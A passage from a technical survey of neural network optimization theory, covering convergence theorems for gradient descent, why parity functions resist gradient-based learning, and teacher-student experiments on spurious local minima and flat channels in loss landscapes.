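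To keep β finite, the proof has to confine the run to a bounded region, which it does with a condition that limits how strongly the descent direction may point away from some reference stationary point. Every loss with a continuous gradient meets this condition for some constant, but in the worst case the constant grows as ε shrinks. The region then grows too, which raises β and reduces the permitted step size. Wang also estimates the step size for a standard random initialization. The estimate depends on the depth and the narrower dimensions of the weight matrices, not the largest width, but its exponent is unspecified and it holds only for tolerances that aren't too small.

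The second theorem states that any stationary point outside the bad set is a global minimum. This follows from the PL inequality, which holds wherever the kernel has no zero eigenvalue.

### Whether the two theorems add up to a global minimum

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum even if it approaches a stationary point, almost all points lie outside a bad set, and every stationary point outside that set is a global minimum. The limit of a run is not a randomly drawn point, so it can lie in the bad set even when every step avoids it.

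This can happen from a wide range of starting points, even with a single weight. Suppose the output is z(w) = w³ − 3w, the label is 5 and the loss is (z − 5)²/2. The loss is zero at w ≈ 2.28. The kernel is (3w² − 3)², which is positive everywhere except at w = 1 and w = −1, the two points in the bad set. From every starting point below 1, gradient flow approaches w = −1, where the output is 2 and the loss is 4.5. This example isn't one of Wang's networks, but Wang acknowledges the same gap, writing that a run may approach stationary points in the bad set from outside.

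In the transformer, a run can approach the bad set only if the output matrix becomes nearly singular or the features in the last feedforward block become nearly linearly dependent across examples. The theorems do not establish whether this happens in realistic training. The proof for maximal-update networks rules out the corresponding failure during training, but only at infinite width.

The time needed is a separate difficulty. The bound on the loss is a product of factors slightly below 1, and it tends to zero only if the eigenvalues μₛ add up to infinity. Three cases show the range, with the constants chosen so that the factor at step s is as given:

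- If the factor is always 0.99, the bound falls exponentially, by a factor of 100 about every 460 steps.
- If the factor is 1 − 1/s from step 2 onwards, the bound after k steps is 1/k of the initial loss.
- If the factor is 1 − 1/s² from step 2 onwards, the bound never falls below half the initial loss, although every step lowers it.

All three satisfy the requirement that μₛ be positive. Wang notes that μₛ may have no positive lower bound over a run, and that convergence may then be polynomial instead of exponential. The one-weight example is even worse because its kernel shrinks exponentially as w approaches −1.

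If η is at most 1/β, an inequality in the proof implies that the gradient norm exceeds ε on at most 2L(θ₀)/(ηε²) steps. With an initial loss of 1 and both η and ε equal to 0.01, that is two million steps. But a small gradient guarantees a small loss only if μ is large enough. At a point where the gradient norm is ε, the loss can be as high as nε²/(2μ). For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this is 2.5/μ, so μ would have to be at least 250 to guarantee a loss of 0.01, and the theorems do not provide a value that large.

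In Wang's account of residual connections, adding the identity to a scaled analytic layer makes the resulting layer's matrix of derivatives invertible almost everywhere, for all but finitely many scales. This may partly explain why residual networks train well, but here too an invertible matrix can be so close to singular that training makes almost no progress.

### Other results from 2026

Mu and Klabjan drop all conditions on width, depth, data and starting weights. Their theorem of August 2026 covers feedforward networks with one output, smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, and squared or binary cross-entropy loss. For a network with D layers, they show that the gradient changes between two points by at most the distance between them times a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in the sizes of the weights at both points. The loss therefore falls at every step if the step size is small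 enough for the current weights and loss.

As the weights grow, the steps have to shrink. Mu and Klabjan prove that the leading term of the polynomial grows no faster than T^((D−1)/D) over T steps. The step sizes then add up to order T^(1/D), and the smallest squared gradient norm seen so far falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/D). Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with two layers and ten billion times as many with ten. In experiments on CIFAR-10, extra layers slowed convergence, which Mu and Klabjan take as a sign that the dependence on depth is real, though a slowdown doesn't establish this particular exponent. Step sizes scaled according to the theory also gave faster and more stable convergence than constant ones.

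The theorem guarantees only a small gradient, and the weights may diverge. For example, it covers a tanh network without biases whose weights all start at zero. The gradient there is zero, so the weights never change and the loss never falls.

Zheng and colleagues prove convergence to the neighbourhood of a global minimum at a fixed, finite width, but for a method other than plain gradient descent. They train in stages, each of which lowers the loss while penalising changes in the network's function. Within a stage, a Gauss-Newton-type flow rescales the gradient to compensate for differences in how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The error then shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the kernel's eigenvalues, even in directions where plain gradient descent would be slow. The proof assumes that the output gradients don't degenerate near the current weights, that each stage has a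 best solution close by, and that the network can closely approximate the ideal change of function at every stage. The last assumption removes much of the difficulty, because a network at a bad local minimum can't approximate a change that would lower its loss.

In the table, n is the number of examples, d the number of values per input, D the number of layers and T the number of steps.

| Theorem | Network | Width | Step size | What training reaches |
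|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and Bach | One hidden layer, units spread over all directions | Infinite | Infinitesimal | A global minimum if the flow converges, with no rate |
| Chen and co-authors | Deep, maximal-update parametrization | Infinite | Set for each layer | A global minimum if SGD converges, with no rate |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | Deep, smooth activation | About n units in the last hidden layer, few elsewhere | Zero except in the output layer | A loss within ε of the minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε |
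| Chatterjee | Deep, smooth increasing activation, linearly independent inputs, positive start | Any | Small constant | Zero loss, exponentially fast |
| Wang | Residual blocks with analytic functions, including transformers | More than nd units in the last feedforward block | Constant, limited by β | A gradient norm of at most ε |
| Mu and Klabjan | Feedforward, smooth activation | Any | Shrinks as the weights grow | A smallest squared gradient norm of order 1/T^(1/D) |
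| Zheng and colleagues | Smooth, with non-degenerate output gradients | Any fixed width | Gauss-Newton-type flow in stages | The neighbourhood of a global minimum, if every stage meets the assumptions |

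## Functions that networks can represent but gradient descent does not learn

The convergence theorems concern the loss on a fixed set of examples. Gradient descent can reach the minimum of this loss without learning the rule that produced the labels, even when some setting of the same network's weights computes the rule exactly. The best-studied case is the parity function, which indicates whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A network with 31 hidden units can compute the parity of 30 bits, but networks ten times as wide have failed to learn it by gradient descent.

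### A small network that computes parity

The algebra is simpler if each bit is 1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. If S is the chosen set of positions among d input bits, the parity is the product

p_S(x) = Π xᵢ, over all i in S.

It is 1 if an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Flipping any chosen bit changes the answer.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units that computes this function exactly, where |S| is the number of chosen bits. Their construction uses the fact that the parity depends only on k, the number of chosen bits equal to −1. All the units receive the same weighted sum of the inputs, which rises by 2 with each additional −1, and they differ only in their thresholds. The network's output is

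N = (2k + 1) + Σⱼ 4j(−1)ʲ max(2k + 1 − 2j, 0),

where j runs from 1 to |S|. When k = 0, only the first unit is on and the output is 1. When k = 1, the output is 3 − 4 = −1. For k = 2 it is 5 − 12 + 8 = 1, and for k = 3 it is 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1. Each further −1 switches on one more unit, whose output weight is just large enough to turn the output back. For 30 bits, the largest output weight is 120, so the solution doesn't need enormous weights either.

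### Failure at about 30 bits

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested whether gradient training finds weights that compute a parity function. They picked a random subset of the d input bits, labelled random inputs with the parity of the bits in that subset, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units. Their construction shows that a little over 1.5d units are enough to represent any parity. They used the hinge loss, which is zero on an example once the output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

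The accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time. For d = 30, the network has 300 hidden units and about 9,600 weights, and a random subset of the 30 bits contains about 15 of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not think that bad local minima or saddle points caused the failure. They argue that the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. Take the squared loss, ½(f(x) − h(x))², averaged over all inputs, where f is the network and h the target. Its gradient is

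E[f(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

where E is the average over inputs and g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Only the second term depends on the target. For each weight, this term is the correlation between the target and one entry of g, meaning the average of their product.

Any two different parities have zero correlation. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and this is 1 as often as −1. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular directions, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies: the squares of a function's correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most the average square of the function. A typical squared correlation is at most 1/2ᵈ of that. Adding up over all the weights gives

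average of ‖∇L_h − ∇L̄‖² ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where the average is over all possible target parities h, L_h is the loss for target h, ∇L̄ is the average gradient, and G² bounds the average squared length of g(x).

At d = 30, the gradients for different targets typically differ from their average by at most G/32,768, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity produced the labels. The bound holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless its gradients are exponentially larger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for a family of classification losses that includes the hinge loss. They also cite a similar result for continuous inputs, where the target applies a periodic function to a weighted sum of the inputs.

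An algorithm with exact gradients could in principle use tiny differences between them, but sampling noise makes this hard in practice. A minibatch of m examples estimates the gradient with an error of order G/√m, so at d = 30 the part of the gradient that depends on the target can be distinguished from the noise only when m is on the order of a billion.

### Statistical queries

Kearns had proved a more general limit in 1998, which applies to any statistical query algorithm. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and receives only the average of φ over the whole distribution, accurate to within some tolerance. Full-batch gradient descent fits this description because each entry of the gradient is such an average. Kearns showed that the number of queries these algorithms need to learn the hardest parity grows exponentially with d.

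A rough count shows why. Suppose φ lies between −1 and 1, and the answers can be off by 0.01. By the Pythagorean argument, at most 1/0.01² = 10,000 parities can shift the average of φ by more than 0.01. For the rest, an answer that ignores the target is within the tolerance, so one query can rule out at most 10,000 parities. With 60 bits there are about 10¹⁸ parities, so the algorithm needs at least about 10¹⁴ queries to rule out all the wrong ones. A network with ten units per bit would have 37,201 weights. If each weight's entry in the gradient counts as one query, the algorithm needs about three billion steps.

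Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses in this as an explanation of what happens in practice. First, the errors in the answers can be chosen adversarially, whereas gradient descent receives either the exact average or an estimate with random noise. Second, the theorem concerns the worst case. It guarantees that every algorithm has some parity it can't learn efficiently, but this parity may differ between algorithms. The theorem therefore can't explain why standard training fails on a particular parity, such as the full parity of all d bits.

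A proof that gradient descent fails to learn one fixed function has to restrict the network and its starting weights, because an unrestricted algorithm could just output that function. Abbe and Boix-Adsera gave such a proof in 2022 for some parities, such as the parity of half of the d input bits. Ordinary training treats all input positions alike, so every set of d/2 positions is equally hard to find, and there are exponentially many such sets. This argument doesn't apply to the parity of all d bits, because there is only one set of all d positions.

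### A theorem for any fixed large parity

Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer of n ReLU units. The weights start from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and gradient descent adds fresh normal noise of the same size at every step. The objective is the correlation loss

F = −E[f(x)p_S(x)],

which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. It has no lowest value, since doubling the output weights doubles F. An F near zero therefore means that the network's output is almost uncorrelated with the parity.

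Their theorem requires d to be at least 30 and |S| to be at least 72 times the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)), where T is the number of steps. After T steps with step size η,

|F| < exp(−|S|/18)

with probability at least 1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) exp(−|S|/18). To make real progress, one of the quantities in the theorem, such as the number of steps or the width, would have to be exponentially large in |S|.

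The proof starts from the gradient for a single hidden unit, whose size depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is on. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average square of this correlation is below 6 exp(−|S|/4) for a unit with random normal weights w and no threshold. They write the square as an average over two independent inputs x and y. As in the kernel calculation for two examples, the probability that a random unit is on for both inputs depends only on the angle between them. This probability can be expanded in powers of x·y/d. Terms with powers below |S| average to zero because they multiply too few bits to include every member of S. Only powers of |S| and above remain, and these are tiny because x·y/d is usually close to zero.

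The gradient is large at some weights. For example, if w is 1 on every chosen bit and 0 elsewhere, the correlation shrinks only polynomially as |S| grows. The proof therefore has to show that training doesn't reach such weights. Because the gradient is negligible almost everywhere, noise dominates the updates and the weights follow nearly a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach the rare regions where the gradient is large.

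This argument works only if the distribution of the weights stays roughly the same in all directions, which is why the theorem uses the correlation loss and normal noise. For squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result only for a single ReLU unit. If |S| is even and at least 4, some setting of the unit's weights gives a loss of at most 1 − 1/(8|S|²), but the loss during training stays exponentially close to 1, the loss of a unit that always outputs zero. They don't prove hardness for SGD, but they conjecture it for a very broad class of architectures.

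The theorem's constants limit its guarantee to large parities. For 10,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is above zero only if |S| is at least 166, whatever the noise level. With ten hidden units per bit and σ = 0.01, the condition on |S| raises this minimum to about 1,300 bits for the full parity. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, training already failed at d = 30, so the theorem shows how the difficulty grows but does not explain that failure.

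### Fitting the examples without learning the rule

The failure on parity concerns the population loss, so it is consistent with the earlier results, in which gradient descent fitted any training labels. For example, there are about 1.07 billion possible 30-bit inputs. If a training set contains 10,000 of them, labelled by a parity, a wide enough network should be able to fit them too, yet it could remain at chance on the rest. This is an inference from those results, not a reported experiment.

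The two cases differ because, on a training set of m distinct inputs, the average squared difference between the gradients for different targets is about G²/m instead of G²/2ᵈ. With 10,000 inputs, a typical difference is therefore about G/100, roughly 330 times as large as for the population loss at d = 30. Gradient descent can use this signal to lower the training loss, but the signal comes from the labels of these particular inputs, and following it need not reveal the chosen bits.

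If the network outputs the right label on the 10,000 training inputs and zero on all the others, its squared training loss is zero. Its population loss is 0.99999, only slightly lower than the loss of 1 for a network that outputs zero everywhere.

As the training set grows, the training loss approaches the population loss. If the set contained all 2³⁰ inputs, the two would be equal, and we could expect gradient descent on the 300-unit network not to reach a global minimum of the training loss, even though one is known to exist. However, the network would not be overparameterized for a training set of that size, which is about a billion inputs.

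The examples themselves contain enough information to find the rule. With bits written as 0 and 1, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. Each labelled input then gives one linear equation in the unknown sᵢ, with arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For three bits, suppose the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

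Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1 (modulo 2, −1 is the same as 1). The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label is the parity of bits 1 and 3. This method is called Gaussian elimination. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the answer with probability above 99.9 per cent, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly. Gradient descent therefore fails on a problem that Gaussian elimination solves easily with the same data.

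### Hard targets on a surface without bad minima

Furman and colleagues show that gradient descent can fail on parity even when the loss surface is not full of bad local minima. They study tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks from a chain to a tree. Each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it by a rule that is linear in each output separately, such as multiplying two numbers. If (1, 0) stands for a 0 bit and (0, 1) for a 1 bit, a single node can compute the parity of two bits, and a tree of n − 1 such nodes can compute the parity of n bits.

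Furman and colleagues study the squared population loss for targets that the tree can represent exactly. They prove that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest possible norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient flow that starts from such weights preserves this property. Even without the norm condition, every point that isn't a global minimum has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. These results hold for every target the tree can represent, including the parities. But by Kearns's theorem, the class of parities can't be learned with polynomially many statistical queries, so a target can be hard to learn even when its loss surface has these properties.

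One suggested obstacle is very flat saddle points. In an example for parity, every entry of every node is 1/2. This has been described as having "halfway" learned the target, but the network gives "odd" and "even" the same value of 1/2 on every input, so it does no better than random guessing. A path to lower loss exists, but its slope is nearly zero at the start. Near this point, moving the weights by a small distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1, where n is the number of input bits. For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so halving the distance reduces this maximum drop by a factor of about 8.6 billion.

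This fits the finding that gradients for parity contain very little information. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from an ordinary random initialization comes near this saddle, or that the saddle causes the failure. They conjecture that something similar happens for other hard targets.

### Special starting weights and parities of a few bits

Gradient training can learn parities from suitable starting weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that SGD can learn anything that some other algorithm learns efficiently from examples, to almost the same accuracy. The proof uses a polynomial-size network whose starting weights make SGD simulate the other algorithm step by step. For parities, that algorithm can be Gaussian elimination. The starting weights don't depend on the target parity, and the construction tolerates some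 noise in the gradients.

The construction processes one example at a time. It doesn't carry over to gradient descent on large batches, for which Abbe and Sandon prove a limit that applies to any starting weights. For a random parity, the probability of error on a new input is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + 2⁻ᵈ)^(1/4), approximately,

where m is the batch size, σ is the noise added to the gradient, and J is the sum of the update lengths when the same network trains on random labels. If J/σ is polynomial in d and the batch is large enough, this is close to 1/2, which is chance. With m = 1 the last factor is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless J is smaller than σ.

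Therefore, no theorem can show that parities are hard for SGD on every network from every initialization. But in this construction the initial weights already encode the learning algorithm and SGD mainly supplies it with data, so the result gives little reason to expect SGD to learn parities from random weights. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a general learning algorithm with SGD in this way.

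Less extreme changes to the network can also help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable LSTM is known to learn the full parity when the target is fixed in advance. Shoshani and Shamir cite a proof that noisy gradient descent makes a little progress on parities if the units have a bump-shaped activation function and the starting weights are whole numbers.

Parities of only a few bits are easier to learn. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy full-batch gradient descent can learn random parities of k bits in polynomial time if and only if k stays constant as d grows. Smaller parities are easier because there are fewer candidates. Among 30 bits there are 4,060 sets of three but about 155 million sets of 15. The same gradient argument bounds the average squared difference between targets by G² divided by the number of candidates, so for three bits a typical difference can be as large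 as G/64, which is a weak but usable signal. Doubling d increases the number of sets of three only about eightfold, so learning slows but remains feasible.

### Training on intermediate steps

Training a network on intermediate labels as well as the final answer can also make parity learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with groups of k small images, each showing a straight line sloping up or down, and labeled each group with the parity of its k slopes. They trained one network on the group label alone and another on the slope of each image as well. The network trained on the group label alone learned much more slowly, and for larger k it made no visible progress, even though they gave it 20,000 training steps and the other only 2,500.

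A transformer can fail to learn a function because no setting of its weights represents it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute the parity of all the input bits for inputs of every length. The proof uses the number of single-bit flips that change the answer on an average input. For parity this number is n, the length of the input, but for a one-layer transformer it grows only about as fast as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two layers are enough in principle, and four are enough with ordinary softmax attention and position codes that don't depend on the input's length. Failure with one layer can therefore reflect a limit on what the model can represent, but with four or more layers, suitable weights exist and the question is whether training finds them.

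*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on written-out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought supervision, can help. The steps combine the k chosen bits in a tree. For eight bits, the first level contains the products of four pairs, the next contains two products of those results, and the last contains the answer. Each step is a parity of only two earlier values, and 30 bits have only 435 pairs, compared with about a billion subsets.

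Earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity efficiently from such steps. This doesn't contradict the result on one-layer transformers, because the model writes out the steps one at a time and therefore runs many times before it answers. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn to answer in a single run. Training begins with all the steps visible and then hides them one level at a time, so that each layer learns to compute one level of the tree. For 1,024 chosen bits, this takes 10 stages, compared with 1,023 if the steps were hidden one at a time. Each stage is a single gradient update on a fresh batch, and the total number of examples is polynomial in the input length.

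The model is much simpler than a practical transformer. After each attention layer, a fixed function turns the average of two values into their product. It maps an average of 1 or −1, which means the values agree, to 1, and an average of 0, which means they differ, to −1, so training only has to learn which two earlier positions to average. A mask prevents each step from using values at its own level or above, and training rounds the weights to whole numbers after every update. The theorem shows that intermediate steps can remove the difficulty in a model built for this task, but it does not cover standard transformers with standard training.

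The matching hardness result, which Huang and colleagues take from Kim and Suzuki (2024), is that polynomially many examples and gradient steps aren't enough without the intermediate steps. It allows small, adversarially chosen errors in the gradient, so it shares one of the weaknesses of Kearns's theorem.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives an upper bound on the error on new inputs for parity. The bound grows linearly with input length when training includes intermediate steps, and exponentially when it doesn't. It assumes that training has found an exact fit whose weights and curvature are no larger than those of a network constructed by hand. Trained networks in the paper's experiments met this condition, with both quantities about 100 times smaller. But because the analysis assumes successful training, it does not establish that gradient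 descent finds the fit. An upper bound that grows exponentially also doesn't prove that the actual error is large.

Intermediate steps also add information about S to the training data, because writing the correct steps for a parity requires knowing which bits belong to S. The label of each lowest-level step depends on just two of those bits, so the network has to find S one pair at a time rather than all at once, as it would from the final answers alone.

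## Experiments with a known best solution

When a network doesn't fit real data perfectly, the optimizer may have failed, or there may be no setting of the weights that fits. Teacher-student experiments remove this ambiguity. A fixed network, the teacher, labels the inputs, and gradient descent trains a second network, the student, to reproduce those labels. If the student has the same design as the teacher and at least as many units, some setting of its weights copies the teacher exactly. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, so if training settles at a higher loss, the optimizer has failed.

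### Matching the outputs and recovering the weights

A student can match the teacher's outputs without having the same weights. Reordering the hidden units never changes the outputs, so the student can at most be expected to recover the teacher's weights up to the order of the units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such equivalences, notes that highly overparameterized networks have large sets of weight settings with the same outputs. A student that fits a finite training set may not resemble its teacher at all. In the experiment by Chizat and colleagues, students with large starting weights reached nearly zero training loss although their units hardly moved.

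For one simple network, matching the outputs on every input does force the student to recover the teacher's weights. The network adds up ReLU units without thresholds or adjustable output weights,

f(x) = Σᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0).

The inputs have independent standard normal entries, and the teacher's k weight vectors are orthonormal. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) shows that the population loss is zero exactly when each student vector is a non-negative multiple of some teacher vector and the coefficients for each teacher vector add up to 1. A student with k units therefore has k! isolated solutions, which are the reorderings of the teacher. With one extra unit, two student vectors can split a teacher vector v in any proportion, such as 0.3v and 0.7v, so the solutions form a continuum.

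Papers on these experiments usually call a student overparameterized if it has more units than its teacher. That is a much weaker condition than being able to fit any labels on a training set.

### Failures at the teacher's size

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, passed random 150-dimensional inputs through a random teacher network with 60 hidden ReLU units. They then used SGD to train student networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units to match its outputs. The larger students converged much faster, but this doesn't show whether the 60-unit student was stuck or only slow to converge.

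Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, could tell the two apart. They used the sum of ReLU units described above, for which the population loss and its gradient have exact formulas, so there was no sampling noise. For each pair of teacher and student sizes up to 20 units, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts with a step size of 0.1 until the gradient for every unit was at most 10⁻⁹. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a bad local minimum.

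| Units in the teacher | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

To rule out saddle points, Safran and Shamir calculated the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives at each end point and bounded the third derivatives nearby. If the loss clearly curves upwards in every direction and the remaining slope is small enough, the loss everywhere on the surface of some small ball is higher than at its centre, so the ball must contain a local minimum. With six units, the ball had a radius of 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ and the loss was at least 0.025, so the minimum was not global. They also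 bounded the rounding errors, which makes the calculation a computer-assisted proof.

With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. When the trained network and the teacher have the same number of units, from 6 to 20, the proof that bad minima exist also covers inputs with more dimensions than the teacher has units. If the dimension is high enough, the proof covers nearly all random teachers, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

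Stuck students of the teacher's size came close to fitting the labels. Their average loss was between 0.020 and 0.033, whereas the best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.17k, which is 1.0 for six units and 3.4 for 20. They therefore accounted for about 97.5 per cent of the variation in the labels at six units and 99 per cent at 20. Restarting would also help at these sizes. If 6 per cent of runs succeed, 50 independent runs have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. But the success rate fell steadily as the networks grew, so larger ones would need more restarts.

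### A unit that points the wrong way

The three failed runs with six units all reached the same minimum, apart from the order of the units. Five student units each ended up within about 18 degrees of a different teacher vector. The sixth should have matched the remaining teacher vector, v₁, but pointed 140 degrees away from it.

This arrangement is stable because a unit that points the wrong way is still partly right. A ReLU can be split into a linear part and an absolute value:

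max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2.

A unit with weights −v₁ has the same absolute-value part as one with weights v₁, but its linear part has the wrong sign. The other units can correct this because the sum of all the linear parts depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Each of the five well-placed units has a component of 0.308 along v₁, and the misplaced unit has a component of −0.60, giving a total of 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. The mismatch in the linear part accounts for only about 2 per cent of the remaining loss.

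The misplaced unit's weight vector would have to reverse direction for the network to reach the global minimum. On the way, it would be perpendicular to v₁, where the unit contributes nothing to the missing term |v₁·x|. Any small change to the weights raises the loss, so gradient descent leaves the unit where it is.

The 36 weights at this minimum take only five different values, because the five well-placed units play interchangeable roles. In *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (2020), Arjevani and Field use this symmetry to study such minima without simulation. They reduce the search for these points to a problem with far fewer unknowns and follow the solutions as the number of units k grows. They also describe two families of bad minima that Safran and Shamir's runs had not found. In the family known from those runs, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k. But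 the average loss at bad minima in the runs rose from 0.020 at nine units to 0.033 at 20, so many of the larger students probably ended at worse minima than the ones in this family.

### Why a few extra units help

With a teacher of 18 units, one extra student unit reduced the failure rate from 90 to 36.9 per cent, and none of the 1,000 runs failed with two. But the number of extra units needed may grow with the size of the teacher. With one extra unit, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent at 12 teacher units to 49.1 per cent at 19. Safran and Shamir caution that students with two extra units may also have bad minima at untested sizes.

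Safran and colleagues prove that splitting one unit into two turns a bad minimum into a saddle point with a downhill direction, provided that the lengths of the weight vectors meet a technical condition, which they checked in experiments. Suppose a student network is at a bad minimum, and we replace a unit with weights w by two units with weights w/2. The outputs stay the same and the gradient is still zero. But the weights of the two new units can now change by equal and opposite amounts. These changes cancel on inputs where both units are on, so the output changes only on inputs where one is on and the other is off. The original unit could not produce this change.

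This doesn't remove every bad minimum from the larger network. In one of Safran and Shamir's runs with eight teacher units and nine student units, seven student units each came close to a different teacher unit, while the other two pointed partly away from the eighth. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that, for several infinite families of symmetric minima, adding two units turns the minima into saddles and creates no new bad minima. For one of the families, adding one unit is enough.

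Extra units make the loss surface around the global minima less regular. When the student is the same size as the teacher, the loss curves upwards in every direction at each solution. Safran and colleagues prove that with any extra units, there are points arbitrarily close to a typical solution where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The PL inequality also fails there, so the standard argument from that inequality can't explain why slightly wider students succeed. They also cite a proof that kernel methods of this kind need a number of units exponential in the input dimension to learn even one ReLU unit, so the kernel regime can't explain this success either.

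Zhou and Ge (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, use a different condition on the gradient because the PL inequality fails. They prove that once the loss is below a certain threshold, every student unit converges to one of the teacher's units and the loss goes to zero. This holds for any student with at least as many units as the teacher, and the convergence rate doesn't depend on the student's size. The theorem covers only the last stage of training. Where bad minima exist, the threshold must be below their loss, so the theorem applies only to runs that have already avoided them.

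### From isolated solutions to a connected set

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider networks with smooth activation functions and adjustable output weights. If the smallest network that reaches zero loss has one hidden layer of r units and only one solution up to reordering of those units, its r! solutions are isolated points. Adding one unit joins them into a single connected set.

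Suppose a student with zero loss has units A and B and a spare unit C, whose output weight is zero. C's input weights can change to match A's without affecting the output, and A's output weight can then shift gradually to C. A is now spare, so it can replace B in the same way, and B can then replace C. A and B have swapped places, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout.

Duplicated units also create unwanted stationary points. Any stationary point of a network that is too small for the task gives rise to flat sets of stationary points in a larger one. Şimşek and colleagues derive formulas that count these sets and the flat sets of solutions. For a task that needs 30 units and a student with 31, each stationary point of a 29-unit network produces about 6.6 unwanted sets for every set of solutions. In a much wider student, the sets of solutions outnumber the unwanted ones. With a four-unit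 teacher, a 45-unit student has at most about two unwanted sets per million sets of solutions, under an assumption about how many distinct stationary points the smaller networks have.

Their experiments are consistent with this trend. With 50 random starts, only a fraction of five-unit students matched a four-unit teacher, while all the 45-unit students did. For a teacher with three hidden layers of four units, slightly wider students typically failed and much wider ones succeeded consistently. But the counts are not probabilities, because each of the counted sets has zero volume and the chance of reaching it depends on how many starting points lead there. Many of the unwanted points are also saddles, which slow a run without trapping it permanently, whereas Safran and Shamir verified true local minima.

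In another experiment, all 50 students with ten units matched a four-unit teacher to a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Şimşek and colleagues then classified all 500 student units. Each was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group with identical input weights whose output weights summed to zero. Removing these groups and merging the copies recovers the teacher, so a wider student can learn the teacher's weights as well as match its outputs. Şimşek and colleagues prove that every exact match must have this form if the inputs cover the whole space and the activation function meets a technical condition, which the standard sigmoid does not.

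### Channels along which weights grow without bound

Splitting a unit does not always create an escape from a local minimum. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of up to five units without thresholds on a smooth function of two variables. Between 10 and 30 per cent of runs ended at points with duplicated units, where the network computed the same function as a smaller one and no small change lowered the loss. With thresholds, these points almost disappeared, but many runs still ended in long channels along which the loss kept falling very slowly.

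In a channel, the input weights of two units approach each other while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. With one input x and an activation function σ, the pair can compute

[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / (2ε).

At ε = 0.01, the output weights are 50 and −50. As ε shrinks, the expression approaches x σ′(wx), the derivative of σ(wx) with respect to w. This is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that can switch it on or off. Two ordinary units can approximate it as closely as desired but would need infinite weights to match it exactly.

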